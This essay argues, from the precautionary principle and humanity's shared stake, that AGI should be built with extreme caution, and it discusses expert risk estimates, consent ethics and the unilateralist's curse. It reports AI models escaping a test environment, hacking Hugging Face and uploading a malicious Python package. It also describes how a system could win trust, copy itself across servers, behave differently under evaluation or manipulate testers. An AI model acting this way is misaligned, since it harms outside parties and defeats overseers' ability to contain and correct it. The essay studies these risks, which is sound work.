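# Extreme Caution in Building Artificial General Intelligence: The Case from Humanity's Shared Stake and the Precautionary Principle

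## What AGI is and what is known about its danger

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is artificial intelligence that matches or exceeds humans across most cognitive work, from writing software to planning a research programme. Older AI systems did one thing well, such as playing chess. Superintelligence is AI that greatly outperforms all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) suggest in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* that it might be as far above people as people are above frogs or fieldmice. Several companies are trying to build such systems. Some people believe that success could irreversibly harm everyone, so the choice to go ahead belongs to humanity and calls for extreme caution.

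Frontier development means training and releasing the most capable current general-purpose AI models. In *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress*, a consensus paper in *Science*, Bengio, Hinton and colleagues (2024) want the closest scrutiny to fall on these few systems because they expect these systems to have the most hazardous and least predictable capabilities. Alignment means getting an AI system to pursue what its developers or users intend. An existential catastrophe is human extinction, or a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's future prospects. Humanity could survive the second kind, for example by living under machines it can never overrule.

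### Why the definition matters

AGI has no agreed definition, and the proposed ones differ widely. Bengio and colleagues describe it as systems that match or exceed human abilities in most cognitive work. Rendall and colleagues set a much higher bar, the abilities of the most competent humans. Mandel (2023), in *Artificial General Intelligence, Existential Risk, and Human Risk Perception*, cites a question on the forecasting site Metaculus under which a machine equals humans once it beats two out of three graduate students from elite universities on a two-hour test. A system could pass that test and still be unable to run a laboratory competently for a year.

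In 2026 the dispute over AGI moved beyond academia. When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, the company said that the "AGI era" had begun, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases Its Latest Model* (2026). But three days later, 钛媒体's *OpenAI 称年底实现 AGI* reported that an OpenAI executive put the company 80% of the way to AGI and expected an internal AGI system by the end of the year. In August, Jensen Huang, head of the chipmaker Nvidia, had told investors that AGI was already here for many tasks, but that the industry could not agree on what intelligence is, let alone on how to measure AGI, according to 新智元's *奥特曼最后一战！4个月后，交付AGI* (2026). This Chinese news report also links OpenAI's end-of-year date to its plans for a stock market listing.

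If a law forbade anyone to build AGI until certain conditions held, companies would already be violating it for many tasks on Huang's reading of the term. On the reading of Rendall and colleagues, the law might not apply to anyone for years. A company that now gains from announcing AGI to investors would also have a reason to insist that its next model falls just short.

Replacing the term "AGI" with a test score only partly solves the problem of definition, because the score depends on the version of the test and the software around the model. ARC-AGI-3 tests AI systems on unfamiliar puzzle games without telling them the rules or goals. Anthropic's model Claude Opus 5 had scored 30.16%. Nvidia then added software that gave it a lasting memory and a supervising program to help it when it got stuck. 新智元 reports that the score rose to 100% without any change to the model's parameters. François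 Chollet, who created the test, objected that Nvidia had used the public demonstration games rather than the actual benchmark. A legal threshold would have to specify in advance which version of the test counts and how much additional software is allowed.

Bengio and colleagues prefer requirements that take effect automatically when AI reaches specified capability milestones. People would still disagree, but about measurements, and evidence can settle at least part of that disagreement.

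### How far AI had come by late 2026

Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta released 12 large models between 7 October and 18 November 2026, bringing their total for the year to 44, according to Amar Ujala's *एआई की रेस हुई तेज* (2026). Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and Google's Gemini 4 Neon came out within ten days in November. Anthropic reports that its model scored 74.2% with tools on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions. TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026) warns that such figures are the vendors' own claims. The newsletter writer thezvi, in *AI #197*, judged GPT-6.2 Astra more intelligent than its predecessors but in many ways less useful.

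The most striking claim of the autumn was a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers open since 1859. Landymore (2026), in *Sam Altman Says He’s Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*, calls the solution AI-written. thezvi, in *AI #196*, credits both Anthropic's Claude and a person, Levent Alpoge, and adds that Anthropic has since used Claude to cut the formal proof from 17.4 million lines to 76,000. How much of the work the AI did alone is therefore less clear than the headlines suggest.

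The effects on computer security reached the public sooner. *The Silent Consensus* (Ball, 2026), an essay by an OpenAI employee, reports that frontier AI systems found critical flaws in some of the internet's core infrastructure, and that some people called the run of disclosures "Black October". Such findings can help defenders repair software or attackers break into it.

OpenAI is open about where it is heading. *People must remain in control of the future*, an essay of 30 November 2026 by its chief executive Sam Altman and its president Greg Brockman, looks ahead to superintelligence and calls it "imperative" to keep building smarter AI. In early December, Altman said that the company's next class of models would be the smartest thing humanity knows of in the universe, as Business Standard's *AI progress 'astonishing', driving 'new renaissance'* (2026) reports. The remark was promotional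 and made at a trade conference, but it also states an aim. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, prefers the phrase "powerful AI". His *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) says that AI is surpassing human capabilities in domain after domain, and proposes speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that builds its own successors without human involvement.

### How such systems could cause a catastrophe

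Bengio and colleagues describe how people could become unable to correct an AI system. Developers train the system with a reward signal, a score for good behaviour that usually fails to capture everything they want, and the system learns to satisfy the score. Training data also never covers every situation, so a system that behaves well in training may pursue something undesirable in a new one. If it is capable enough, people may be unable to correct it. It could win their trust, acquire money, copy itself across servers and exploit security holes to achieve whatever goal it has.

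People could also hand power to AI systems without those systems seeking it. AI works faster and more cheaply than people, so a company or an army that insists on human checks loses ground to one that drops them.

Testing offers limited protection on either path because a test can show that a model has a dangerous capability but cannot reliably rule one out. Bengio and colleagues add that an advanced system might behave differently when it is being evaluated. They also acknowledge that researchers have no consensus on exactly how extreme risks arise.

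People also disagree about how fast AI could improve. AI that speeds up AI research could produce an even better AI researcher, which could then do the same. This loop would leave little time to notice mistakes. Rendall and colleagues think its early stages may already be visible, since AI now writes AI software. They also report the sceptics' reply that even brilliant ideas still have to go through procurement and production, which do not speed up just because research does.

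### Risk and uncertainty

People face risk when the possible outcomes have usable probabilities, and uncertainty when they do not. Someone who buys a used car of a common model faces a risk. Garages have repaired thousands of these cars, so an insurer can work out how often the gearbox fails and price a warranty. If the same buyer instead chooses a one-of-a-kind car that a hobbyist built in a shed, the buyer faces uncertainty, because nobody has a record from which to work out the odds that its gearbox will fail.

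Deriving a probability from experience requires a class of similar past cases. Mandel points out that no class closely matches human extinction through misaligned AGI, so people on both sides argue from loose analogies. He treats the question as a case of what the economists John Kay and Mervyn King call "radical uncertainty". People can still give a number, but it expresses the strength of their belief.

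The danger is also hard to estimate because it depends on how carefully people build and govern the systems. Amodei makes this point when he rejects the picture of AI development as "a set of grim cosmic dice" with a fixed chance of disaster. He thinks people can make the risks very small with the right choices. He runs a company that builds these systems, which is a reason to discount his confidence. Any estimate of the danger is partly a forecast of how developers and governments will behave, and they can change their behavior in response to it.

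### What experts estimate

Experts have answered several different questions about AGI, and public debate tends to blur them. A 2023 survey of 2,778 AI experts, which Rendall and colleagues cite, found a 50% chance that AI could outperform humans on nearly all tasks by 2047. This estimate concerns when AI might reach that capability and does not measure the likelihood of harm.

In a forecasting tournament published in 2023, participants estimated the probability that AI causes human extinction by 2100. Mandel reports that the median estimate was 3% among 32 AI experts, 2% among 48 experts on other existential risks, and 0.38% among 89 "superforecasters", people with an excellent record on short-range questions. The median was also 2% in a separate group of 912 college graduates.

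The median AI expert therefore gave a probability of extinction from AI about eight times as high as the median superforecaster did. AI also produced more disagreement than any other threat in the tournament, and the AI experts disagreed among themselves more than the other groups did. It is unclear which group deserves more trust. The superforecasters showed their accuracy on questions that resolve within a few years, unlike this one. The AI experts know the technology, but people who already worry about AI may be more likely to study its risks. Neither group has a track record of predicting extinction. The ranking of threats looks somewhat more reliable than the probabilities. The superforecasters considered extinction from AI about five times as likely as extinction from nuclear technology, and the AI experts' 3% is also roughly five times the 0.55% that a separate group of nuclear experts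 gave for nuclear technology.

Estimates of this kind also change quickly. Between November 2022 and July 2023, Metaculus forecasters' expected date for an AI catastrophe, should one happen this century, moved from 2050 to 2038. ChatGPT's release at the start of that period showed that capabilities were advancing, but it is less clear that it justified a twelve-year shift. These figures and the tournament's also predate every model now in use, which limits their value as evidence about the risk today.

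*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) is the largest recent exercise. It is a Delphi study, in which experts answer anonymously, read one another's reasons and then answer again. The 272 participants, from 37 countries, took part in up to three rounds between September and November 2025. For each of 24 kinds of AI risk, they divided 100 points among five levels of harm over the next five years, from negligible to catastrophic. They did this once assuming that companies and governments carry on as they are, and once assuming "pragmatic mitigations", meaning cost-effective efforts to reduce the risks.

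The panel estimated that, if nothing changes, 18 of the 24 risks each have at least a 10% chance of causing catastrophic harm by 2030. The estimate was highest for AI systems with dangerous capabilities, at 21.5%, followed by weapons and cyberattacks at 21.0%. With mitigations, both estimates fell to about 12% and the estimate for misalignment fell by eight percentage points to 9%, but none fell below 5%. The experts evidently believe that precautions work, but that a lot of danger would remain if the precautions were only moderate.

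In these figures, "catastrophic" means, for example, more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses, so a cyberattack that killed nobody but cost $101 billion would qualify. Saeri and colleagues note that forecasting tournaments with a much stricter threshold, 800 million deaths in one case, produced estimates of 0.01% to 0.35% for 2030. The estimates for the 18 risks can't be added to get a total, because one disaster could count under several of them.

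The choice of panel matters too. Of the 826 people whom the researchers invited directly or through colleagues, 163 completed the survey. Others joined through channels that included a public form where experts could nominate themselves. Participants rated only the risks in their own specialities, so some averages rest on as few as 34 people. Saeri and colleagues concede that volunteers for such a survey may be more concerned than others in their field. Participants disagreed most about how much probability to put on the catastrophic end of the scale. The study is decent evidence that informed people expect a serious chance of very large harm within a few years, but it provides almost no evidence about extinction.

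Saeri and colleagues describe the International AI Safety Report, a review of the evidence whose latest edition appeared in February 2026, as a catalogue of threats ranging from algorithmic bias to catastrophic loss of control. A mainstream review now lists loss of control among the dangers of AI, but this does not establish how likely loss of control is.

### The incidents of 2026

Until 2026, most of the evidence about loss of control was opinion, theory or laboratory demonstration. That year, AI models from OpenAI broke out of a closed test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a real platform where developers share AI models, and Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to the real public library of Python software. Both episodes appear in *Anthropic has delayed its next Claude model by at least six weeks* (Gangwar, 2026), a report on one of the slowdowns that companies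 announced later that year.

These leading developers had strong commercial reasons to avoid an embarrassing containment failure, but their systems still reached outside computers. Anyone whose plan for safe AGI begins with testing it in a sealed environment now has to explain why that environment would contain a more capable system.

The incidents do not show that extinction is likely. Escaping a test environment is one step on the path that Bengio and colleagues describe, and the later steps of holding on to resources and defeating people who try to stop the model are harder. A model that oversteps its bounds during a test may also have no aim beyond the task its developers set, and be pursuing it by means they failed to rule out. That is still dangerous, but in a different way from a machine whose goal is to get rid of its makers. Each incident adds to a record that engineers can use to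 judge the risk of containment failing, but no such record can exist for extinction in time to be useful.

### Two separate claims

The case for extreme caution on humanity's behalf combines two claims. The first is that the decision whether to build AGI belongs to humanity, and no company or single government may make it alone. The second is that whoever makes the decision should do so with extreme caution.

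A person can accept the argument from humanity's shared stake and reject the precautionary one. Someone who expects AGI to be safe and beneficial may still think that everyone should have a say, because it would remake everyone's life, and humanity might then vote to build it quickly. Sam Altman's position is somewhat similar. He writes that society will have to decide how much smarter than people it is comfortable with AI becoming, in a post that NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026) reproduces. He wants limits, but his company's essay treats building smarter AI in the meantime as imperative.

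It is just as coherent to hold the reverse combination, that AGI demands extraordinary care but eight billion people have no workable way to decide anything, so leaving the decision to a few careful people is the best available option. Amodei leans in this direction. He wants developers to slow down and asks democratic governments and industry to govern the pace, with the United States seeking coordination with China. He also insists that authoritarian states must not build AI first. Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas* finds that OpenAI's and Anthropic's November proposals differ mainly in who decides, which OpenAI leaves to agreement among the laboratories and Anthropic leaves to the law.

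Because the claims are separate, an objection can defeat one without weakening the other. Strong evidence that AGI would be safe would remove much of the reason for extreme caution, but it would not give a company the right to remake the world without asking. And if no institution could speak for humanity, whoever decides would still have just as much reason to be careful.

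## Is it wrong to expose everyone to a risk they have not accepted?

The most direct moral argument against letting companies build AGI on their own authority is that they would expose everyone to a risk without their consent. This argument applies even if a catastrophe is unlikely, as long as its probability is high enough to matter.

1. Building AGI carries a non-negligible chance of killing or permanently disempowering everyone.
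2. Nobody can opt out of this risk.
3. Most people have not agreed to it.
4. Imposing such a risk on people without their agreement needs a special justification.
5. The reasons developers have for going ahead do not supply one.

If all five premises are true, developers wrong everyone by going ahead, even if the gamble pays off and nobody gets hurt.

Superforecasters' median estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction is 0.38%, which is far from negligible when everyone would die. In practice, nobody can opt out of this risk, because refusing to use AI does not protect a person from a superintelligence that someone else builds. Nobody has asked the world's population for permission. Most of the dispute is therefore about whether imposing a risk without agreement needs a special justification, and whether developers have one.

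### The taxi and the bridge

In *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, the mathematician Häggström (2025) starts with a family in a taxi approaching a canal as the bridge begins to lift. The driver offers to jump the gap, which would save five minutes but carry a 1% chance of killing everyone in the car, and any sane passenger would refuse.

Häggström compares the driver to Sam Altman, who was deciding in August 2025 whether to release GPT-5. He sees three differences: the odds are known in the taxi but not for a new AI model, the stakes are far larger for AI, and the driver at least asks his passengers. Häggström thinks all three oblige Altman to be even more careful than the driver. It is less clear that the larger stakes do, because the possible gain has grown along with the possible loss. The taxi case shows that nobody should risk lives to save five minutes, but it leaves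 open whether somebody may risk lives for a cure for cancer.

OpenAI released GPT-5 that month and has released stronger models since, without a catastrophe. This does not show that the releases were acceptable, since a driver who lands the jump safely was still reckless. Häggström gives the earlier example of GPT-4. In its technical report, OpenAI judged that the model was "probably not yet capable of" copying itself and gathering resources, and called for further research into these risks. It released the model anyway, much as the Manhattan Project ran the first nuclear test before its physicists had fully ruled out igniting the atmosphere.

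### How much risk is too much?

No one can demand zero risk. Häggström would not object to a model with a 10⁻³⁰ chance of ending civilisation, because crossing a street probably carries a greater chance of starting a chain of events that leads to a world war. The question is harder when the chance is one in a million. With eight billion people alive, that probability amounts to 8,000 expected deaths, a terrible toll for one product. Häggström takes this figure seriously but does not treat it as decisive, since multiplying tiny probabilities by enormous losses can lead to absurd conclusions.

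The computer scientist Scott Aaronson uses the term "Faust parameter" for the highest probability of extinction from AI that a person would accept. He puts his own at 2%, because many other things threaten humanity and AI might save people from them. Häggström does not state his own number but says it is far below the current risk, which he puts in double-digit percentages.

He also warns against applying such a limit to one model at a time. If every release carried an independent 2% risk, humanity would more likely be extinct than alive after 35 releases, and the chance of surviving the 44 large models that came out by mid-November 2026 would be 41%. The real risks are not independent, and a minor update adds much less danger than a major advance. But a company that asks only whether its next model is safe enough leaves out the risk from all the other models, so any limit on acceptable risk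 has to cover the whole enterprise.

Häggström wants developers to show convincingly, before release, that the risk is small. He doubts that their tests can show this, partly because developers have to run a model to test it. A model that is very good at manipulating people could manipulate the testers before anyone knows it has this ability. The Hugging Face break-in supports his broader point that testing can itself expose outsiders to risk, although it involved no manipulation of staff.

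### The developers' reasons

Häggström rejects the idea that the heads of AI companies are unaware of the danger. Altman has described the worst case as "lights out for all of us", and in 2023 Dario Amodei put the risk at 10% to 25%. Häggström suggests that they carry on because they expect someone else to build AGI if they stop, each thinks humanity is better off if their own company gets there first, they are confident of solving alignment in time, and the market rewards them. He admits that guessing at other people's motives is fraught.

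Profit does not justify imposing a risk on people who will not share the money. A developer's confidence in its own safety would help justify the risk only if the developer could show outsiders good grounds for it. At most one of the companies that believe they are the safest can be right. OpenAI's founders distrusted DeepMind, and Anthropic and xAI then grew out of distrust of OpenAI, with each new company adding a competitor to the race.

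The claim that someone else would build AGI anyway is harder to dismiss. If it is true, a company that stops may do little to reduce the danger. But every company can say this about the others, so although the claim may excuse one company, it cannot justify what they are all doing together. Häggström compares this reasoning to always defecting in a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by betraying the other, but both do worse if they both betray than if they both cooperate.

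Häggström's list leaves out the most serious candidate for a special justification, which is that AGI could cure diseases and make people much richer. Unlike the other reasons, this one is based on the interests of the people who bear the risk. Looking at risks that people already impose on one another can help us judge whether it is enough.

### Driving, flying and power stations

Drivers put pedestrians at a small risk of death without asking them. Pilots do the same to families in the houses below, and power stations expose their neighbours to pollution or the chance of an accident. Most people accept all three. In *If No One Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Decker uses everyday cases to argue that people who think in terms of moral duties could hardly oppose AGI without hypocrisy, since they drive to work and talk to strangers who might catch the flu from them.

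Decker is right that exposing others to a risk of death is not always wrong. The philosopher Hansson (2004) agrees in *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk* that an absolute right against risk would make society impossible. If everyone had a veto, you could stop me from driving through your town and I could stop you from heating your house with coal. The result would be what he calls "a society of stalemates".

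One possible answer is that a right against harm no longer applies when the probability of harm is low enough. The philosopher Robert Nozick pointed out that it is difficult to know where to set the limit. People who believe in strict rights think that stealing even a penny violates someone's rights. Since they accept no minimum size for a harm, it is unclear how they could justify a minimum probability.

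Another approach is to add up the risks and benefits and allow whatever comes out ahead. Hansson illustrates the problem with a gas leak in a chemical factory. The manager can send in the only available repairman, who has a 90% chance of dying, or release the gas, which gives each of 10,000 neighbours a 0.1% chance of dying. Sending the repairman would cause 0.9 expected deaths and releasing the gas would cause ten, so the sum favours sending him. Hansson argues that a rational person could still refuse to send him, because it would be unfair to him and violate his rights. A sum of risks and benefits also does not show whether the people who bear the risk are the ones who benefit.

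### Hansson's criterion

Hansson proposes that everyone has a right not to be put at risk by others, but that this right can be overridden. He then looks for the conditions that override it.

If a risk were allowed only when the person exposed to it gained more from it than she lost, nearly all traffic would have to stop, because a pedestrian gains nothing from a particular stranger's drive. But she gains from a rule that lets everyone drive, including her. People also trade different kinds of risk. Someone may live near a factory whose products she never uses, and use products from another factory that pollutes someone else's air. Hansson therefore looks at the whole social system of risk-taking and asks whether it works to each exposed person's advantage.

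Even this is not enough, because a society could give all its dangerous jobs to a lower class whose members are only slightly better off than they would be outside society. So Hansson adds that a person may be exposed to a risk only as part of an equitable social system of risk-taking that works to her advantage. Whoever wants to impose a risk must be able to justify exposing this particular person, not just show that the total benefits exceed the total risks.

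Driving on well-regulated roads comes close to meeting this standard. Flying over houses probably does too, since the risk is tiny and almost everyone benefits from air transport in some way. A power station may not meet it if its neighbours breathe the smoke while the profits and most of the electricity go elsewhere.

The risks of AGI are much less reciprocal. For example, a company building AGI in California exposes a farmer in Bolivia to a risk of death, even though she does not use AI and poses no comparable risk to its staff. She might benefit if AGI leads to better medicine, but nothing entitles her to a share of its benefits. Häggström expects that even a successful AGI would "wreak havoc" in every part of the labour market, so she could end up worse off even if there is no catastrophe.

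Defenders of AGI can reply that many accepted practices also fail Hansson's test. For example, wealthy countries' emissions harm poor farmers who gain little from them. This is a fair point, but it may only show that those practices are unjust as well. Hansson calls the test preliminary. Steigleder, in *Risk and Rights*, judged that work on which risks are compatible with people's rights had not gone beyond philosophical sketches.

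The criterion does not permanently rule out AGI. If developers could show that the risk was very small and the farmer had a secure claim to part of the benefits, the exposure might well benefit her. But those conditions would have to hold before anyone exposed her to the risk, and at present they do not.

Ordinary risk-taking also provides for compensation. A driver who injures a pedestrian has to pay, usually through insurance. *Contractualism and Compensation for Risk Impositions* notes that people often treat compensation as part of what justifies risky everyday activities. After human extinction, there would be nobody to pay or receive compensation. If people survived but had lost control to machines, they could not enforce a claim.

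### One shared risk or many separate ones

Contractualism is a family of moral theories in which the test of an action is whether it can be justified to each person it affects, as Rethink Priorities' *If contractualism, then AMF* explains. It suits the consent argument because it does not simply add up gains and losses across people. But contractualists disagree about how to treat risk.

Ex ante contractualism judges a policy by each person's prospects beforehand. *On Ex Ante Contractualism* defines the right policy as the one that satisfies the strongest individual claim, where a claim's strength depends on how much the person can expect to gain or lose. This explains why driving is acceptable. Each person has a small chance of dying in an accident but gains a lot from being able to travel, so nobody has a strong complaint in advance.

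The theory gives less predictable results when applied to AGI. Suppose AGI carries a 5% risk of killing everyone and, if it goes well, has a 20% chance of curing a disease. A healthy child who would have lived another 70 years and never needed the cure loses 3.5 expected years. A patient with one year left, whom the cure would give 20 more years, gains about 3.75. The patient's claim is slightly stronger, so the theory favours going ahead, however many healthy children there are. At a 10% risk, the child's claim is twice as strong as the patient's, so the theory opposes going ahead. These numbers are invented, but they show that the gamble is not automatically wrong under ex ante contractualism and that the answer depends on probabilities nobody knows.

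The theory also treats two very different situations alike. In one, each of eight billion people faces a separate 1% risk of death, so about 80 million will die. In the other, there is a 1% chance that everyone dies and a 99% chance that nobody does. Each person's prospects and the expected number of deaths are the same in both cases.

Ex post contractualism looks instead at the complaints people would have once the outcome is known. This makes it hard to justify driving, because somebody is certain to die on the roads and that person's complaint is much stronger than anyone's interest in a convenient journey. It can also make the shared gamble look better than the separate risks, because the separate risks are practically certain to produce millions of victims, while the shared gamble has a 99% chance of producing none. A contractualist who discounts complaints by the chance that anyone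 will have them would find it much easier to justify risking everyone at once.

There is some reason to accept this conclusion. In a shared catastrophe the developers would die along with everyone else, so nobody could accuse them of sacrificing some people for the sake of others, as the factory manager sacrifices the repairman.

Still, there are good reasons to think the shared risk is worse. Hansson points out that adding up expected losses works well for road safety because there are so many separate accidents that luck evens out. If compulsory seat belts reduce expected deaths in a region from 400 a year to 300, about 100 more people will survive each year. Luck can't even out over a single event that ends everything, and Hansson gives nuclear war as an example.

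People also learn from ordinary accidents. After a plane crash, investigators look for the cause and engineers change the design, which makes flying safer and is part of the reason for accepting its risk. Extinction would leave nobody to learn from it, so driving and flying are poor precedents for AGI even if the risk to each person were equally small.

Philosophers have tried to repair both versions of contractualism. Suikkanen, in *Ex Ante and Ex Post Contractualism*, argues that people's objections should be based on both the harms they suffer and the risks they live under. Francis (2024), in *Aggregating Small Risks of Serious Harms*, starts from the view that many fairly serious harms can outweigh one very serious harm, but that no number of trivial harms can. Contrary to the most popular ex ante and ex post views, he argues that it is sometimes right to prevent a small risk of harm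 to many people. If he is right, it may be wrong for developers to impose a risk even when each person's share of it is small.

### Would people accept the gamble?

A defender of AGI could admit that people have not agreed to the risk but argue that they would if the benefits were large and widely shared. Doctors reason this way when they operate on an unconscious patient, because they cannot ask the patient and waiting could be fatal. The public can be asked, and whether waiting for its answer would do great harm is a separate question.

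It is also hard to say what people would agree to. The philosopher John Rawls thought that people choosing the rules of a society without knowing their own place in it would make the worst position as good as possible. The economist John Harsanyi thought they would maximise expected utility, the average value of the outcomes weighted by their probabilities. Rawls's choosers would probably refuse a gamble with extinction, while Harsanyi's might take it. Hansson argues that nobody has shown how people who use different rules could reach agreement. If they all used the same rule, that rule would determine the choice, and the imagined agreement would add nothing. Mogensen (2024) reports Lara Buchak's view that people choosing for others should by default be highly risk-averse.

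Aaronson's 2% limit shows that at least one thoughtful person would accept a substantial risk. But he cannot accept it for anyone else, and he would need to know the odds to apply his limit. Amodei's 2023 estimate of 10% to 25% is at least five times that limit. The AI experts' median estimate is also above it, but the superforecasters' is well below. Someone with Aaronson's limit could therefore accept or refuse AGI depending on which forecasters he trusts.

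The limited evidence about what people want points towards refusal. Häggström cites reports on American opinion in 2023 and British opinion in 2025 as signs that most people in the West want to slow the race to superintelligence. Two countries are a small part of the world, and wanting to slow down is different from wanting to stop, but this evidence still counts against assuming that people would accept the risk. Widespread use of chatbots is only weak evidence of consent, since people can pay for a useful product without agreeing to let its maker risk everyone's life.

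Häggström accepts that the medical standard of informed consent cannot apply here, because a veto for every person would stop all large projects, and without a veto some people could not opt out. He asks instead for democratic consent, through elections in which AI risk is a central issue and voters understand it. This would be better than imagined consent, but the people who voted no would still face the risk.

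### People who cannot be asked

Future people cannot vote or agree to anything, and if they count, the stakes are far larger. Häggström reports an estimate by the philosopher Nick Bostrom that 10¹⁶ people could live on Earth in the future. On that figure, a one-in-a-million chance of extinction means an expected loss of ten billion lives, more than the number of people alive today. But Häggström has come to see this reasoning as an impractical detour, because the danger to people already alive is reason enough to act.

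An argument about consent is also hard to apply to future people. Curran (2022), in *Longtermism, Aggregation, and Catastrophic Risk*, argues that efforts to reduce catastrophic risk usually rest on only very weak individual claims from people in the far future, whether one judges by prospects or by outcomes. Their interests look overwhelming only when added together, and many people who care about individual rights reject adding them this way. If humanity dies out, future people will also never exist, so it is unclear who has been wronged.

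Permanent disempowerment is different because future people would exist, and they would have lost their freedom through a decision made before they were born. Young children are in a similar position today, since they are exposed to the risk but too young to agree to it.

### Whether to build AGI at all

Alignment researchers tend to assume that AGI is worth having if it can be made safe. In *Smart Enough to Go Extinct?*, Klotz (2026) argues that the first question is whether anyone should build AGI at all.

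Klotz challenges this with evidence from evolution. Horseshoe crabs have existed for more than 450 million years without general intelligence, while *Homo sapiens* has existed for about 300,000 and has invented several ways to destroy itself. Small bodies and varied diets helped animals survive the asteroid impact 66 million years ago, but paleontologists do not list intelligence among the factors. Klotz thinks general intelligence is dangerous by nature because it lets a species change its environment faster than it can foresee the consequences, and that even a well-aligned AGI would have this problem.

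The evolutionary evidence only weakly supports a conclusion about AGI. Klotz compares one species with whole groups of species that have survived for a very long time. Humans belong to a long-lived group too, since mammals survived the asteroid impact. Humans are also the only example of a species with human-level general intelligence, and they have not died out. Klotz acknowledges that his argument is suggestive rather than conclusive, and that artificial systems may differ from animals. He takes most seriously the objection that intelligence could prevent extinction, for instance by deflecting an asteroid. He answers that people seem to create new dangers faster than they learn to control them.

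He wants the people who propose to build AGI to show that its risks are manageable, though he does not call for a ban. He adds that they may owe something to the systems themselves. If an AGI could suffer, its makers would have brought it into existence without its consent, as parents do with a child, and would be responsible for whether it could live well.

His point about the order of the questions is sound even without the biology. If an AGI's developers intended to rule, it could do exactly what they intended and still leave everyone else powerless.

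## Who should decide whether AGI is built

Even a developer who cared only about the common good would have a reason not to decide alone. When any one of several people can go ahead with a project that affects everybody, the most optimistic person ends up deciding for all of them, so harmful projects go ahead too often. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) describe this problem, which they call the unilateralist's curse, in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*.

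One of their examples is Thomas Austin, a wealthy grazier who imported a dozen or two rabbits from England to Australia in 1859, thinking that a few could do little harm. Many other people could have done the same but had not. The rabbits multiplied and destroyed large areas of farmland. Austin could cause this without being malicious or unusually foolish, as long as he was more optimistic than everyone else who could get rabbits.

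### The arithmetic of acting alone

Suppose a project is harmful, and each of N developers has the same probability p of wrongly judging it safe. If they make their mistakes independently, the chance that they all judge it correctly is (1 − p)^N. The chance that at least one of them goes ahead is therefore:

1 − (1 − p)^N

If five developers are each independently wrong 10% of the time, the chance that at least one wrongly goes ahead is 1 − 0.9⁵, or 41%. If they voted and all followed the majority, the project would wrongly go ahead only if at least three were wrong, which has a 0.9% chance.

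The same problem arises in reverse when any one member of a group can block a project. Suppose each of the five has a veto, the project is good, and each has a 10% chance of wrongly judging it harmful. They will block it 41% of the time, while a majority vote would again go wrong less than 1% of the time. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg cite the United Nations Security Council as a real example, since any of its five permanent members can veto a resolution. The curse is therefore a reason not to let one party decide for everyone, whether by building AGI or by forbidding it, but it does not show that AGI is a bad idea.

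Real developers do not judge independently, because they read the same research and hire one another's staff. If their shared evidence is good, each of them is less likely to be wrong. If they share a blind spot, they will all be wrong together and a vote will not help. Suppose each of five developers is wrong 10% of the time, and that half the time they all form a single shared judgement and otherwise they judge independently. A harmful project then goes ahead about 25% of the time if anyone can act alone and about 5% of the time under majority rule. If they always thought alike, both figures would be 10%.

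A vote among AI companies would be especially prone to shared blind spots, because people who think AGI is too dangerous to build rarely start a company to build it. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg make the general point that a vote among those able to carry out a project leaves out everyone who could have acquired that ability but chose not to.

Two more of their assumptions fit AI companies badly. They assume that everyone acts for the common good, but a company also has investors to satisfy, which gives it another reason to go ahead. They also assume that the project is equally good or bad whoever carries it out, but each AI company tends to think AGI would be safer in its own hands. The curse applies to that judgement too, because the most self-confident company is the most likely to act on it.

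### Can developers correct for the curse themselves?

*Rational unilateralists aren't so cursed*, a forum post, objects that the unilateralist's curse need not affect every group of agents. Someone who knows about it can allow for it, as a sensible bidder at an auction does by offering less than the item seems to be worth. In an example from Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, four people could each go ahead with a project, and each should do so only if it looks good by a margin of about one standard deviation, roughly the size of a typical error in their estimates. If only one person could go ahead, they would need no such margin.

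Setting a higher bar helps only if everyone does it, because a company that sets one does not stop a rival that has never heard of the curse or that believes it has already been cautious enough.

Another forum post, *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, uses history to defend acting alone. Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, which revealed how badly the Vietnam War was going, although most colleagues with access to them would presumably have voted against it. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg concede that lone dissenters have often brought about progress, but reply that people may remember the successes better than the failures. Even a long record of successful dissent is little comfort in the case of AGI if a single failure could kill everyone, which Ellsberg's leak could not have done.

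### What the deciding body would need

The unilateralist's curse is a reason to decide together, but it does not determine who should take part. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg imagine three agents who could carry out a project, two of whom are in favour. Almost all of the millions of other people it would affect are against it. A vote among the three would approve the project, which seems wrong. They also see a case for excluding some of the agents who could act. If a country intends to go ahead whatever the result, it is unclear why the others should let it vote.

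Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn (2018), in *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI*, list several reasons for letting many people take part in political decisions. Wide participation can bring in more information, ensure that more people's interests count, and help people see the decision as legitimate. It may also be valuable in itself. But they also want whoever governs the transition to superintelligence to have wisdom, technical understanding and the ability to act fast. These aims conflict, because a body that includes everyone will be slow and will contain few experts. They suggest that slowing AI down enough for slower institutions to keep up could ease the conflict.

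Their counterpart to the Bolivian farmer is a little girl in a village in Azerbaijan who has never heard of AI. They think fairness entitles her to a share of the benefits in return for the risk she bears. That would not give her a say in the decision, and the possible decision-makers differ greatly in how far they would represent her.

### Company boards

The boards and executives of a few companies currently make most of the decisions about whether to build AGI. A board answers to shareholders, and in some companies it is also responsible for a stated public mission. It does not represent a girl in Azerbaijan, or even the company's own customers.

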